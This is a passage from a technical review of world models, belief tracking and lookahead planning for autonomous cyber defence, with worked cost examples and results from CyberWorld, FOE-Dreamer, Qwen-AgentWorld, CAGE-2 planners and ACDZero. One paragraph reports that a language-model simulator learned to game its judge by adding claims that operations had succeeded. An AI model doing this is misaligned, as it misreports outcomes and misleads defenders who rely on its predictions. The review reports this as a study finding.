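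That baseline is a fixed rule that places decoys and then stops. A run counted as a success once its return (the total reward in an episode), averaged over the last ten episodes, exceeded the rule's. The main comparison was with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used model-free method. The team also trained PPO with CyberWorld's graph encoder to test the encoder without a world model.

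The table shows the average number of steps before the first success on the 15-machine network. Where some runs never succeeded, the average covers only the successful runs, and the number of successful runs is in brackets.

| Attacker | CyberWorld, graph version | PPO with the same encoder | Standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server downtime | 3,600 | 25,875 (2 of 3) | 3,078,400 (1 of 3) |
| Server downtime, breadth-first | 5,525 (2 of 3) | 4,017 | 2,310,400 (2 of 3) |
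| Data theft | 4,600 | 11,367 | 2,630,400 (2 of 3) |
| Data theft, breadth-first | 15,750 | 9,117 | never |

Where standard PPO succeeded, it needed roughly 400 to 850 times as many steps as CyberWorld. The world model doesn't explain most of that gap, because PPO with the graph encoder has no world model and was about as quick as CyberWorld. It succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, the same as CyberWorld's graph version, and was faster against both breadth-first attackers. The two kinds of PPO also differ in their training set-up and in how the team scored them. Standard PPO had to beat the rule in periodic evaluations of 30 episodes, while the other methods were scored on a ten-episode average, which a lucky streak could lift above the threshold.

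Standard PPO did not always need millions of steps. Against the plain server-downtime attacker on the 50-machine network, it outperformed the rule after about 457,000 steps, about 15 times the 29,580 that CyberWorld needed.

### Keeping the gain

The results after the first success are a better argument for the world model. The graph version of CyberWorld beat the rule in 30 to 49% of its later episodes, depending on the attacker, while PPO with the same encoder did so in 12 to 28%. PPO also kept placing decoys beyond the limit. Late in training against the plain server-downtime attacker, it incurred more than two penalties per episode, while CyberWorld incurred fewer than two per hundred episodes.

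CyberWorld's results are still modest. The rule itself would presumably beat its own average in about half its episodes, so even 49% is closer to a draw than to a clear win. Against the breadth-first data thief, the graph version's median return over the last 200 episodes was −4, which is worse than the 0 a defender scores by doing nothing. First crossings therefore overstate the method's performance. A company would care about how the policy behaves in the months after training, and on that measure CyberWorld barely improves on placing some decoys and leaving them in place.

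### Larger networks

All 12 runs of the graph version reached the success threshold with 25 machines, nine did with 50, and only four did with 100. None of the 100-machine runs against the breadth-first server-downtime attacker succeeded.

Part of the decline comes from the limit on training steps. Every run had 52,500 steps, enough for 1,050 episodes on the smallest network but only 157 on the largest, where episodes are longer, and returns were still rising when training stopped. *CyberWorld* reports that the number of episodes needed stayed roughly constant as networks grew, but that figure covers only successful runs, which excludes any run on the largest network that needed more than 157 episodes. Longer runs would settle the question, but they would require substantial hardware for the graph version, which needed 43 gigabytes of graphics memory at 100 machines, compared with 10 for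 a version without the graph.

The graph seems worthwhile when an attack follows the network's connections. Against the breadth-first data thief, the version with the graph succeeded in one run out of three at both 50 and 100 machines, while the version without it never succeeded at either size.

### What the model failed to predict

In another test, a trained model saw the first four steps of an episode and then predicted the rest without further observations. Its predictions stayed broadly right about the machines, but it sometimes put decoys in the wrong slots and could miss new alerts when the attacker reached another machine. It often predicted a reward near zero when the attacker touched a decoy. These are the events a defender most needs to foresee, and they depend on the attacker's hidden progress. The test is an illustration and has no accuracy figure.

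The model's missed alerts harm CyberWorld's policy during training, when it practises on sequences in which the attacker is too quiet. They do no direct harm during an attack, because the policy acts without consulting the model. A planner that used the same model at decision time might choose to wait during an attack because the model predicted that nothing was about to happen.

CyberWorld's defender can only place and remove decoys. A misplaced decoy wastes some of the decoy budget but does not cut anyone off from a file server. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the most important use of prediction for an autonomous defender, which is determining whether isolating a system would do more harm than the attack.

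### Learning with isolation and reboots

*FOE-Dreamer* does some of this. Its defender protects eight virtual machines that run real software. Every five seconds it can isolate a machine, reboot it, raise its logging level, set up a decoy or wait. Isolating a machine actually cuts off its scripted users. The reward falls when these users lose their sessions or when the attacker advances.

The latent state has three parts: one for the effects of the defender's actions, one for ordinary user activity and one for the attacker's recent behaviour. This should stop the model from attributing an employee's burst of logins to an isolation at the same moment. The separation largely worked in a check on recorded episodes, where the user part accounted for 72 to 79% of the variation in user activity and the defender part accounted for only 14 to 18%.

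After three days of training, FOE-Dreamer lost 48 points per episode against a cautious attacker, who withdraws at the first sign of a decoy, and 38 against a bolder one. Rainbow, the better of two model-free methods, lost 102 and 76, and a hand-written playbook lost 138 and 88.

Some of that lead comes from a record of the attacker's real moves, which the attacker part learned from during training and the model-free methods did not receive. A version with no attacker part and a single latent state lost 78 and 58 points. The world model alone therefore reduced Rainbow's losses by about a quarter, and the two methods' results overlap across five seeds each.

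The user part predicts the next moment of user activity on the assumption that it doesn't depend on the defender's action. Isolation breaks this assumption, because the user part will expect employees to go on using a server that the defender has just isolated. The network that predicts rewards takes all three parts as input and has to compensate for this error. The researchers also saw the policy alternate between isolating and rebooting machines while its estimate of the attacker was still unsettled, which disrupted users for no benefit.

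An episode takes about eight minutes, so the eight parallel copies of the network could record at most about 4,100 episodes in three days. No company would let a half-trained policy practise isolating its own servers thousands of times, so even a method that needs relatively few episodes requires a copy of the network, with the problems of keeping it up to date. It would also need a wider range of attackers, because the tests used the same two scripts as the training.

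### Language models that predict text

Much of a defender's evidence is text, such as log entries and command output. One version of CyberWorld was given its alerts as sentences, which it processed with an off-the-shelf language model. In all three runs it beat the fixed rule against the breadth-first data-stealing attacker. It took 7,850 steps on average to do so, half as many as the graph version.

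A language model can also be the world model. It takes a description of the system, the history so far and a proposed action, and predicts the text that the system would return, such as a log entry or terminal output. Engineers don't have to choose in advance which details of the system to encode, and a person can read the prediction.

In *Toward World Models for Network Defense*, Molina-Markham, Potteiger and colleagues use language models to make training conditions more realistic. Most of them work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They start with small general-purpose models from Meta, Google and Microsoft and train them further on recordings from FARLAND, MITRE's environment for training network defenders. The resulting FARLAND Network Models generate the actions of the network's users and the traces they leave, including security logs. Logical rules inside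 FARLAND then check that actions and effects are consistent. Such a rule would presumably reject a login to a machine that is switched off.

This could help correct a weakness in some emulators, whose artificial users come and go according to a formula. Molina-Markham and colleagues report that the generated behaviour resembles recorded behaviour in its main features, even on network configurations the models had not seen, but they describe the results only in words. They were still building the models into the next version of FARLAND, where they planned to compare defenders trained with and without them. That comparison will be more informative than the resemblance, because a defender can train on realistic traffic without learning anything useful.

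*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger effort by Alibaba's Qwen team, draws on more than ten million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including Linux terminals, software projects and Android phones. In training, the model first learns to continue the recordings, then learns from about 7,000 worked examples to reason before it predicts. Finally, it practises making predictions, and another language model scores them against the real response.

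The team had the same problem with uneventful steps as CyberWorld's developers. Many responses in the recordings merely repeat the request, so in the first stage the team counted only 5 to 10% of the text in these responses towards the training error.

More worryingly, the model learned in the final stage to raise its score by adding claims that the operation had succeeded. A defender relying on such a model would read that an isolation had worked even if it had failed. The team countered this partly by basing a tenth of the reward on automatic checks, which such claims cannot influence.

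### How accurate the text predictions are

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports measures of accuracy. Its benchmark compares 2,170 predictions with real responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 grades each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, and the average becomes a score out of 100. Separate automatic tests check narrower abilities. The table gives four models' results on terminal sessions, the closest of the seven environments to a defender's work.

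| Model | Judge's score | Predicts errors correctly | Keeps track of earlier changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, larger version | 57.7 | 77.7% | 51.2% |
| The same model before this training | 55.3 | 65.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 88.7% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 81.0% | 56.1% |

Specialized training helped, but general-purpose models did about as well without it. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score from the judge on terminal sessions, 59.2. In the automatic tests across all seven environments, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld came fourth of the 15 models, although it is ranked second in the accompanying text.

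The last column matters most for planning. It covers cases in which a later result depends on a file or setting that an early command changed. The best model got these right 56% of the time. A repair is a long series of such dependencies. For example, a defender that closes a port with its second command needs to know that the port is closed when it issues its ninth.

The judge's scores also overstate how useful the model would be to a defender. The judge requires an exact match for anything that follows from the session itself, but accepts a plausible guess about files and software that existed before it, because the model has no access to them. A plausible guess at the contents of a firewall's configuration file is useless to somebody about to change it. A digital twin contains the real file, or at least a recent copy. The terminal sessions also come from ordinary computing tasks, in which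 nobody is working against the agent.

Giving the model more detail about the starting state helps. The Qwen team used its world model to train an agent for multi-step tasks in office and other software. Without detailed instructions about the simulated environment, the agent's success rate on a test with real software fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the instructions described the hidden state and specified which difficulties the simulator should introduce, the rate rose to 36.1%.

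### Agents that predict before they act

An agent can also make such predictions for itself. The Qwen team trained a smaller model to make them and then used it as an agent for terminal tasks. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the agent wrongly predicted that a new routing rule would be enough and tried variations until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the messages before checking the routing rule, so it changed the list of accepted recipients and solved the task.

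Across all the terminal tasks, the accuracy of explicit predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the share of tasks solved rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The accuracy figures cover only steps where the agent chose to make a prediction, so they may be a poor guide to accuracy on harder steps. At 78.3% accuracy per step, five predictions in a row would all be correct only about 29% of the time if errors were independent.

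Other agents simulate possible actions in a world model before choosing one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists WebATLAS (2025), which simulates actions on websites; MobileDreamer (2026), which sketches a phone's next screen; and Imagine-then-Plan (2026), which looks ahead to adapt its plans. It also cites Qian and colleagues (2026), who found that current agents use world models poorly. The agents had no reliable way to decide when to run a simulation or to work its predictions into their plans.

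In network defence, a language-model incident responder from February 2026 looks ahead in a similar way. In the system by Gao, Chen and Li, a language model writes the rollouts before a twin tests the commands. Both systems avoid part of the difficulty that Qian and colleagues describe, because lookahead is built into a fixed procedure and the agent doesn't have to decide when to simulate.

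## Working out what the attacker has already done

Every rollout starts from some state, and if that state is wrong, even a perfect simulator leads to bad decisions. Suppose the defender's simulator starts with an intruder on the file server and nowhere else. It correctly predicts that, from this state, isolating the server would stop the theft, at a cost of $20,000 in lost work. But suppose there is a one in ten chance that he has already moved to the backup machine, which holds the same documents. From there he would still succeed 80% of the time, for an expected loss of $400,000, so isolating only the server costs $20,000 + 0.1 × $400,000 = $60,000 on average. Isolating both machines for $30,000 would be cheaper. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) Running more rollouts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all start from the same wrong state.

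The defender has only partial evidence of the true state, such as logs and alerts in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) or measurements from industrial networks in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026).

### The belief update

After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the defender's old belief into a new one:

bₜ(s′) = η · Z(oₜ | s′, aₜ₋₁) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ₋₁) · bₜ₋₁(s)

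The sum gives the predicted probability of s′ by adding up the chances that each state the system may have been in led to s′. The factor Z is the probability of the actual observation if s′ is the true state, so states that make that observation more likely gain weight. The number η scales the results so that they add up to one.

For a single machine whose state does not change between checks, only Z matters. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker has compromised the machine. A detector catches 90% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean machines. After one alert,

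P(compromised | alert) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

Suppose 100 of 100,000 machines are compromised and 90 of those set off the detector. The 99,900 clean machines produce 999 false alarms, so only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or 8.3%, come from compromised machines.

If a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alert, independently of the first, the probability of an intrusion rises to 89%. Of the 90 compromised machines that set off the first detector, 81 also set off the second, but only about 10 of the 999 clean ones do.

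### Base rates in intrusion detection

People tend to guess a much higher figure than 8.3% because they overlook how rare intrusions are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied it to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 2 in 100,000 records are intrusive. Even a detector that catches every intrusion must limit false alarms to about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it raises false alarms on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

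Detecting more intrusions does little to increase the share of alarms that are real. At the stricter false alarm rate, raising detection from 70% to 100% increases that share only from 58% to 66%.

Axelsson was mainly concerned with the person who reads the alarms. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, cites studies of industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false. An autonomous defender would keep acting on the alarms, which may be worse. At the looser rate, Axelsson's site has about 100 false alarms a day, so a playbook that isolated a machine after each one would cut off every machine more than once a day on average.

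His probabilities were assumptions, as he acknowledged, and a company under constant attack would have a higher base rate. But Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that the fallacy was still in effect and that there was no clear understanding of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. Ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time" policies as a middle course.

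### Alerts with a common cause

The 89% figure is based on the assumption that one false alarm on a clean machine doesn't make a second more likely, but in practice it often does. For example, a new backup tool that reads thousands of files and sends them across the network may set off both the file-access and network-traffic detectors.

The table shows the probability of an intrusion after two alerts. The second detector still catches 90% of intrusions, but its false alarm rate on clean machines that have already set off the first detector varies.

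| False alarm rate after a first false alarm | Probability of an intrusion after both alerts |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 89% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 8.3% |

In the last row, the second alert is equally likely with or without an intruder, so it adds no evidence. More generally, *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (2025) proves that, in its model, sensor information lowers the defender's expected cost only if the sensor is informative.

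A defender that treats every alert as independent can therefore become almost certain of an intrusion after ten alerts from one harmless backup tool. To avoid this, either Z has to give the joint probability of the alerts, or the state has to include harmless causes such as "a new backup tool is running". Engineers can use a copy of the network to measure how often alerts occur together, but only if the copy also runs the harmless programs that cause them.

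### Particle filters

The exact update is impractical for a whole network. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) put the number of states in CAGE-2, a small benchmark, at about 10³⁹. The update considers every pair of old and new states, so each step would involve about 10⁷⁸ terms.

A particle filter instead represents the defender's belief as a sample of possible states, called particles. If 83 of 1,000 particles have an intruder on the file server, the defender believes there is an 8.3% chance that an intruder is there. Le and Stadler update the sample as follows.

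1. Pick a particle at random from the old sample.
2. Set the simulator to that state and run the action the defender actually took.
3. Keep the resulting state if the simulated observation matches the real one. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Repeat until the new sample is full.

Discarding runs that don't reproduce the real observation can waste many of them. If the observation had a one in 10,000 chance under the old belief, the filter needs about 10,000 runs for every particle it keeps. If the simulator cannot produce the observation at all, the procedure as written never ends. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) uses a less wasteful version, which moves all the particles forward one step and then draws a new sample from them, favouring those that make the real observation more likely. As the number of particles grows,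 the result approaches the exact belief.

When intrusions are rare, it can take many particles to represent one reliably. With a 0.1% chance of compromise, a random sample of 1,000 particles contains no compromised state 37% of the time. Unless the simulator allows a new intrusion to begin, later alerts cannot add a compromised state to that sample, and the defender would have to explain every alert as a false alarm.

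Le and Stadler trained a policy that acts on the filter's output and compared it with CARDIFF, the leaderboard policy that Hammar also tested. Against the attacker that takes over one zone at a time, their policy scored −11.6 over 100 steps and CARDIFF scored −16.6 (closer to zero is better). Against the more direct attacker the gap was smaller, with −12.8 for their policy and −13.8 for CARDIFF. The two methods differ in other ways, so the filter may not account for the whole gain.

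Their policy also receives only one particle drawn at random from the belief, because the full belief would be far too large an input. When the belief gives an 8.3% probability of an intruder, about one draw in twelve contains one, and that input looks the same as it would at 89%. Because the input doesn't distinguish these two situations, the policy will have trouble learning when to investigate first.

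Both filters also need a simulator that includes the attacker's script. Hammar and colleagues relax this requirement slightly by making the attacker's strategy part of the hidden state, so the filter can estimate which of two known scripts the attacker is following, though a real attacker may follow neither.

### Reconstructing an attack with a language model

A language model can propose what the attacker did without choosing from a list of complete scripts. In the system by Gao and colleagues that rehearses every command, a fine-tuned model reads the alerts and measurements and writes a sequence of attack steps, each with a target machine. The twin replays these steps, and the system compares the result with the real evidence. The comparison covers which machines are affected, what access the attacker gained, which services are running, whether there are signs of a backdoor, which alerts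 appeared and whether the attack path is possible. The model then revises its account.

The team generated 20 accounts of each attack and counted how many included each real step. The table gives the results for two of the three scenarios.

| Scenario | Attack step | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Password guessing, SSH (remote login) | 50% | 55% |
| Novice | Password guessing, Telnet (older remote login) | 60% | 70% |
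| Novice | Password guessing, FTP (file transfer) | 25% | 55% |
| Novice | Shellshock exploit | 40% | 45% |
| Novice | Gaining administrator rights | 75% | 75% |
| Experienced | SambaCry exploit | 95% | 95% |
| Experienced | Password guessing, SSH | 90% | 95% |
| Experienced | Gaining administrator rights | 15% | 65% |
| Experienced | Attack on the web application's database | 90% | 90% |
| Experienced | Search server exploit | 90% | 90% |

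In the expert scenario, the model found all four steps every time, before and after revision.

The largest improvement was in the experienced scenario, where the number of accounts that included the attacker gaining administrator rights rose from 3 in 20 to 13. Replay is well suited to catching this kind of omission because, if an account leaves the step out, the attacker in the twin ends up with an ordinary user's access while the real evidence shows administrator rights. Several of the other improvements are only one extra account in 20 and could be chance.

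Gao and colleagues report that the model recalled only 50% of the real steps in the novice scenario and 76% in the experienced one. These figures match the averages of the per-step results before revision, but the revised averages are 60% and 87%. By the revised figures, the model still missed two in five steps of the attack that was supposed to be the simplest. The novice guesses passwords on three similar services, and the traces may be hard to tell apart.

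The model also lists steps the attacker never took. In the expert scenario, 88.9% of the steps it listed were real, or about one false step for every two accounts. A false step could lead the defender to repair a healthy machine.

Surprisingly, the novice scenario still had the highest recovery rate, at 90%. Perhaps a standard repair works on a machine whatever the attacker did there. Or missed steps may have little effect on the result, because a trial succeeds when the planned repairs are complete, and a machine missing from the account might never be included in the plan. The first explanation would be good news for defenders, but the published results don't show whether it is correct.

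During the repair, a second fine-tuned model predicts the state several times, and the frequencies of its answers become the belief. This looks like a particle filter but lacks the step that weights each state by how well it explains the evidence. If the model makes the same mistake in every answer, the belief will assign a high probability to something false. The belief also stores a separate probability for each machine, so it cannot represent "the intruder is on one of these two laptops, but not both".

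### Missing logs, late alerts and quiet attackers

The absence of an alert is evidence against an attack only if the detector is working. After the alert that raised the belief to 8.3%, no alert from an independent working detector would lower it to 0.9%. If that detector's logs never arrived, the belief should stay at 8.3%. A program that records both cases as "no alert" will wrongly lower the belief when it has only lost evidence. In the running example, the defender can cause this loss itself, since isolating the file server also cuts off log collection. An attacker may also switch logging off, so missing logs can themselves be a reason for suspicion.

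Alerts can also arrive late. *Gather or Act?* (2026), which covers cyber incidents in industrial plants, gives each item of evidence an event time, an arrival time and an expiry time. The source of an item may also retract it. Suppose the defender restores a laptop at 10:10, and at 10:20 an alert arrives about an event there at 10:00. If the defender treats the event as new, it will restore the laptop again. It should instead return to its belief as of 10:00, add the alert and repeat the later updates, so it has to store its old beliefs or particles.

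An attacker is harder to deal with when his actions raise no alerts, which can happen even if he takes no special care to hide. In Le and Stadler's model of CAGE-2, the exploit that gets him onto a machine may raise an alert, but his next step, from ordinary access to full control, raises none. The defender therefore sees the same thing at either level of access, although removing the malware works only against ordinary access. If the attacker has full control, he stays until the defender restores the machine.

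If the attacker uses a method that the detector cannot see, a check that finds nothing is not evidence that the attacker is absent. A model with its detection rate still set to 90% will nevertheless divide the odds of an intrusion by about ten after each such check, and by about a thousand after three.

A lack of alerts is also more reassuring about one machine than about a whole network. In the running example, a machine with no alert has a 0.01% chance of being compromised. If the company has 1,000 such machines, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them is compromised.

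A defender with poor sensors may do better with an action that works whatever state the network is in. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (2020) compares repairing individual machines in a miniature network with resetting the whole network. Targeted repair works well when sensors can identify the compromised machines, and a full reset is the failsafe when they cannot.

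### When more evidence is worth its cost

The defender can also look more closely before it acts. It might scan the server's memory, query another log or ask an employee whether she installed a backup tool. *Gather or Act?* defines the value of such a step, q, following the decision theorist Ronald Howard:

VOI(q) = min J(a) − J(q)

J is the expected total cost, including later actions, and the minimum is over the actions that don't gather evidence. J(q) includes the cost of gathering evidence, so gathering it is worthwhile when the value is positive.

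After one alert on the file server, the defender believes there is an 8.3% chance of an intruder. Leaving the server connected costs about $33,000 on average, so without more evidence the defender should isolate it for $20,000. If a free, instant check could show whether there was an intruder, the defender would isolate the server only in the 8.3% of cases with one, at an average cost of about $1,700. The check is therefore worth about $18,300.

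An imperfect check can be nearly as good as a perfect one. Consulting the second independent detector lowers the average cost to about $5,000, mostly from intruders it misses, so the consultation is worth about $15,000. If the backup tool would set off that detector half the time, consulting it is worth only about $6,000.

Evidence that cannot change the decision is worth nothing in this calculation. After two independent alerts, the estimated probability that the server is compromised is 89%. If a third detector stayed silent, the probability would fall to 45%, but leaving the server connected would still cost about $180,000 on average. The defender should isolate the server whatever the third detector reports, so there is no reason to wait for the report. To save time, Hammar and colleagues' planner similarly doesn't consider analysing a machine already believed to be compromised, or running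 any analysis whose result no later decision could use.

Gathering evidence also gives the attacker time. Even the free, perfect check isn't worthwhile if the intruder has more than about a 46% chance of completing the theft during it. Similarly, in CAGE-2, analysing a machine carries no direct penalty but uses the defender's turn, and it can save at most the 1-point penalty for an unnecessary restoration. During that turn, the defender loses 0.1 points for a compromised client computer and 1 point for a compromised enterprise server. Counting only these penalties, investigating before restoring can be worthwhile on a client but not on an enterprise server that is already compromised.

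*A Supervisory Control Approach to Dynamic Cyber-Security* (2014) found a similar pattern in a model where the defender can inspect a computer at a cost, wipe and reinstall it, or do nothing. As one cost parameter rose, the best choice changed from reinstalling immediately to inspecting first, and then to mostly doing nothing. Inspection was most useful in the middle of the range, where neither reinstalling nor doing nothing was clearly better.

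## Comparing possible responses by looking ahead

After two independent alerts, the defender estimates an 89% chance that an intruder is on the file server. Based on the calculations so far, it should isolate the server, but those calculations include only the effects on the server and its documents. Isolation also cuts off the security logs, which the defender may need for its next decision.

### One step ahead, then two

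Suppose the defender has two options (with invented figures, as before). It can isolate the server immediately for $20,000, or it can first move log collection to another machine for an extra $2,000. If the intruder is real, there is a 5% chance that they complete the $500,000 theft during the move.

A defender that looks only one step ahead, as far as the isolation itself, gets these average costs:

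- isolate at once: $20,000
- move the logs first: $22,000 + 0.89 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $44,250

The move seems to cost $24,250 and achieve nothing, so the defender isolates the server at once.

One more step reverses the order. Without the logs, the defender is blind to what happens on the other machines, and a real intruder has a 30% chance of continuing elsewhere and stealing the same documents. Isolating at once therefore costs

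$20,000 + 0.89 × 0.30 × $500,000 = $153,500

If the logs keep arriving, the defender sees the intruder's next login and shuts him out, so moving the logs first still costs $44,250.

Assuming that the logs always reveal him is optimistic, but moving them first is still better as long as they reduce his chance of continuing from 30% to below about 25%. Isolating at once would be better if that chance were under about 5% even without the logs.

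The one-step comparison would have given the same answer as looking further ahead if engineers had noticed the problem beforehand and added a $150,000 charge for losing the logs while an intruder is active. Many planners similarly add an estimate of all later costs at the point where the simulation stops, and the simulation can be shorter when that estimate is more accurate.

### Estimating a cost from rollouts

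Two options and two steps are easy to work out by hand, but a real network has far too many possible sequences of events, so the planner simulates a random sample of them. For each candidate action a, it does the following.

1. Draw a starting state from the belief. About 89 draws in 100 have an intruder on the file server.
2. Carry out a in the simulator and record the cost and the next state.
3. Choose the later actions with a simple fixed rule, called the base policy, for a set number of steps H.
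4. Add up the costs of this rollout.
5. Repeat until there are M rollouts, and average their costs.

As a formula, the estimated cost of action a under belief b is

Q̂(b, a) = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₖ γᵏ C(sₖⁱ, aₖⁱ), with a₀ⁱ = a

where i counts the rollouts from 1 to M and k counts the steps from 0 to H − 1. The planner takes the action with the lowest Q̂. In the example, each rollout of isolating at once costs either $20,000 or $520,000. If 27 out of 100 end in a theft, the estimate is $155,000, close to the exact $153,500.

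This average is the cost of taking action a and then following the base policy, which may be a poor one. If the base policy never reads the logs, moving the intruder doesn't make them any less likely to continue elsewhere, so the move looks like a waste of money. A planner can therefore reject a good first action because the base policy doesn't make use of it.

### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search reduces this problem by improving the later actions as well. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, five steps give ten billion sequences, so the search can't try them all. It spends most of its simulations on the sequences that have gone well so far.

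The CAGE-2 planner of Hammar and colleagues uses a tree in which each node stands for a history h of actions and observations. The node stores N(h), the number of simulations that have passed through it, and Ĵ(h), their average reward. The planner repeats five steps until its time runs out.

1. **Select.** Starting from the present, follow the branches with the best scores to the edge of the tree.
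2. **Expand.** Add a branch for each action worth considering there.
3. **Roll out.** Simulate onwards with the base policy for a set number of steps, then add an estimate of the remaining reward.
4. **Add the observation.** Create a node for the first observation in that rollout, so that later simulations can choose a different action after each observation.
5. **Back up.** Update the count and the average of every node on the path.

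The score in the selection step is

Ĵ(h) + c √( ln N(h⁻) / N(h) )

where h⁻ is the history one step shorter and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 simulations the search has tried one action 80 times with an average reward of −10, and another 20 times with an average of −12. With c = 10, their scores are −7.6 and −7.2, so the search tries the second action next, in case its poor average was bad luck.

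When time runs out, the defender takes the first action with the best average. Hammar and colleagues prove that this choice converges to the action that is optimal in the simulator as the search time and the number of particles in the belief grow without limit. The proof assumes that the planner leaves out only actions that can't be part of an optimal strategy. In practice the planner approximates this step, and the approximation is guaranteed to be exact only when the base policy is already optimal.

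### Replanning after each observation

The search produces a tree of plans, but the defender carries out only the first action. It then waits for the real observation, updates its belief and searches again.

Suppose the defender moves the logs, and an employee then confirms, before the server is isolated, that she installed a backup tool that morning. The belief drops from 89% to, say, 2%. Leaving the server connected now costs 0.02 × $400,000 = $8,000 on average, so the defender should call off the $20,000 isolation. If the logs instead show a login from the server to the backup machine, the new search starts with two compromised machines and can include the option of isolating both.

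Replanning also makes the defender less dependent on distant predictions. A simulated fifth step affects the choice of the first action, but by the time the real fifth step comes, the defender has four new observations. But it can't take back the first action. If the defender isolated the server at once, replanning later won't recover the log entries it missed as a result.

### Tree search in CAGE-2

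Hammar and colleagues compared their planner with CARDIFF, the leaderboard policy that trains in advance, and with a plain tree search. Their planner uses a graph of which variables affect which to prune the search tree by 90 to 95%. For example, it leaves out starting a decoy that is already running or restoring a machine that is clean according to the belief.

The table gives the average rewards over 100 steps, where closer to zero is better.

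| Defender | Training | Time per decision | Direct attacker | Zone-by-zone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIFF | 2,000 minutes | 0.0001 s | −13.7 | −17.2 |
| Pruned tree search | none | 0.1 s | −21.3 | −17.4 |
| Pruned tree search | none | 1 s | −17.4 | −16.3 |
| Pruned tree search | none | 15 s | −13.0 | −15.9 |
| Plain tree search | none | 15 s | −30.9 | −45.2 |

With 15 seconds per decision, the pruned search does about as well as CARDIFF or slightly better. The averages come from three random seeds, and Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that some differences are not statistically significant. Le and Stadler later beat CARDIFF using a policy trained in advance instead of tree search.

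Pruning matters more than search time. Against the direct attacker, plain search improved only from −38.7 to −29.5 when the time per decision rose from 0.05 to 30 seconds. But pruning makes the planner depend more on its belief. If the belief wrongly shows a machine as clean, pruning removes the option of restoring it, however long the planner searches.

The paper describes the planner as a hundred times more efficient than CARDIFF in computing time, but this is true only if the planner is rarely used. At 15 seconds per decision, an episode of 100 steps takes 25 minutes of search, so after 80 episodes the planner has used as much time as CARDIFF's training.

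The better argument for tree search is that it adapts to a changed network. In the shuffled-layout test that brought CARDIFF down to −429, the pruned search scored −13.32 and the plain search −29.51. Both scores match the fixed-layout results to two decimal places, so they are probably from the same runs, reused on the assumption that the layout doesn't affect a planner. That assumption is reasonable if the planner's simulator contains the new layout. A company would therefore get the benefit of adaptability only if it kept the simulator up to date.

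### Searching during training

A defender can also use tree search to train a policy, then act on that policy without searching. *ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this in CAGE-4, a larger successor to CAGE-2. Five agents defend a network whose layout changes every episode, with 5 to 15 machines per subnet. Each agent observes only its own part of the network and can send the others eight-bit messages.

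The method follows MuZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching inside a model it had learned. A graph network turns each agent's observations into a latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state and the reward after an action, so the search doesn't need the simulator. Before each action in training, the agent runs 16 simulations, selecting branches by

Q(s, a) + c₁ · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, a′)) / (1 + N(s, a))

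Here Q is the average result so far, N counts visits, the sum runs over all actions a′, and P is the probability that a prediction network gives to action a. P is very important because 16 simulations are too few to try every action even once. In a subnet of 15 machines, an agent can analyse, restore or place a decoy on any of them, which makes 45 possible actions before counting traffic blocks.

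After the search, training adjusts the policy to choose actions in proportion to how often the search visited them. The deployed defender uses only this trained policy and simulates nothing when an alert arrives, although *ACDZero* in one place describes its approach as planning at decision time.

Li and colleagues tested it over 100 episodes of 500 steps against one type of attacker. GCN, the strongest of the three baselines, uses a graph network without search. The other two, PPO and DQN, receive the network as a fixed list of numbers.

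| Defender | Average reward | Clean machines | Recovery actions that hit a compromised machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDZero | −150.0 | 82% | 71% |
| GCN | −193.7 | 74% | 61% |
| PPO | −597.3 | 21% | 14% |
| DQN | −606.2 | 19% | 12% |

The paper reports a 29.2% gain over GCN, but the gain is 22.5% when measured in the usual way, against the baseline's own score. GCN ranked fifth on the CAGE-4 leaderboard, so the comparison doesn't show how ACDZero would do against the leaders. About three in ten of ACDZero's recovery actions still target healthy machines.

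Most of ACDZero's advantage over PPO and DQN seems to come from the graph representation, because GCN has no search and already closes most of the gap. Search then adds about 44 points. A version that kept the search but didn't train the policy to imitate it scored −175.2, so the imitation contributed more than half of those points. ACDZero needed 30,000 training episodes and GCN needed 40,000, but each ACDZero step took 2.5 times as much computation. Li and colleagues call the training times comparable, although ACDZero's total computation was nearly twice as high.

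### A language model that simulates the recovery

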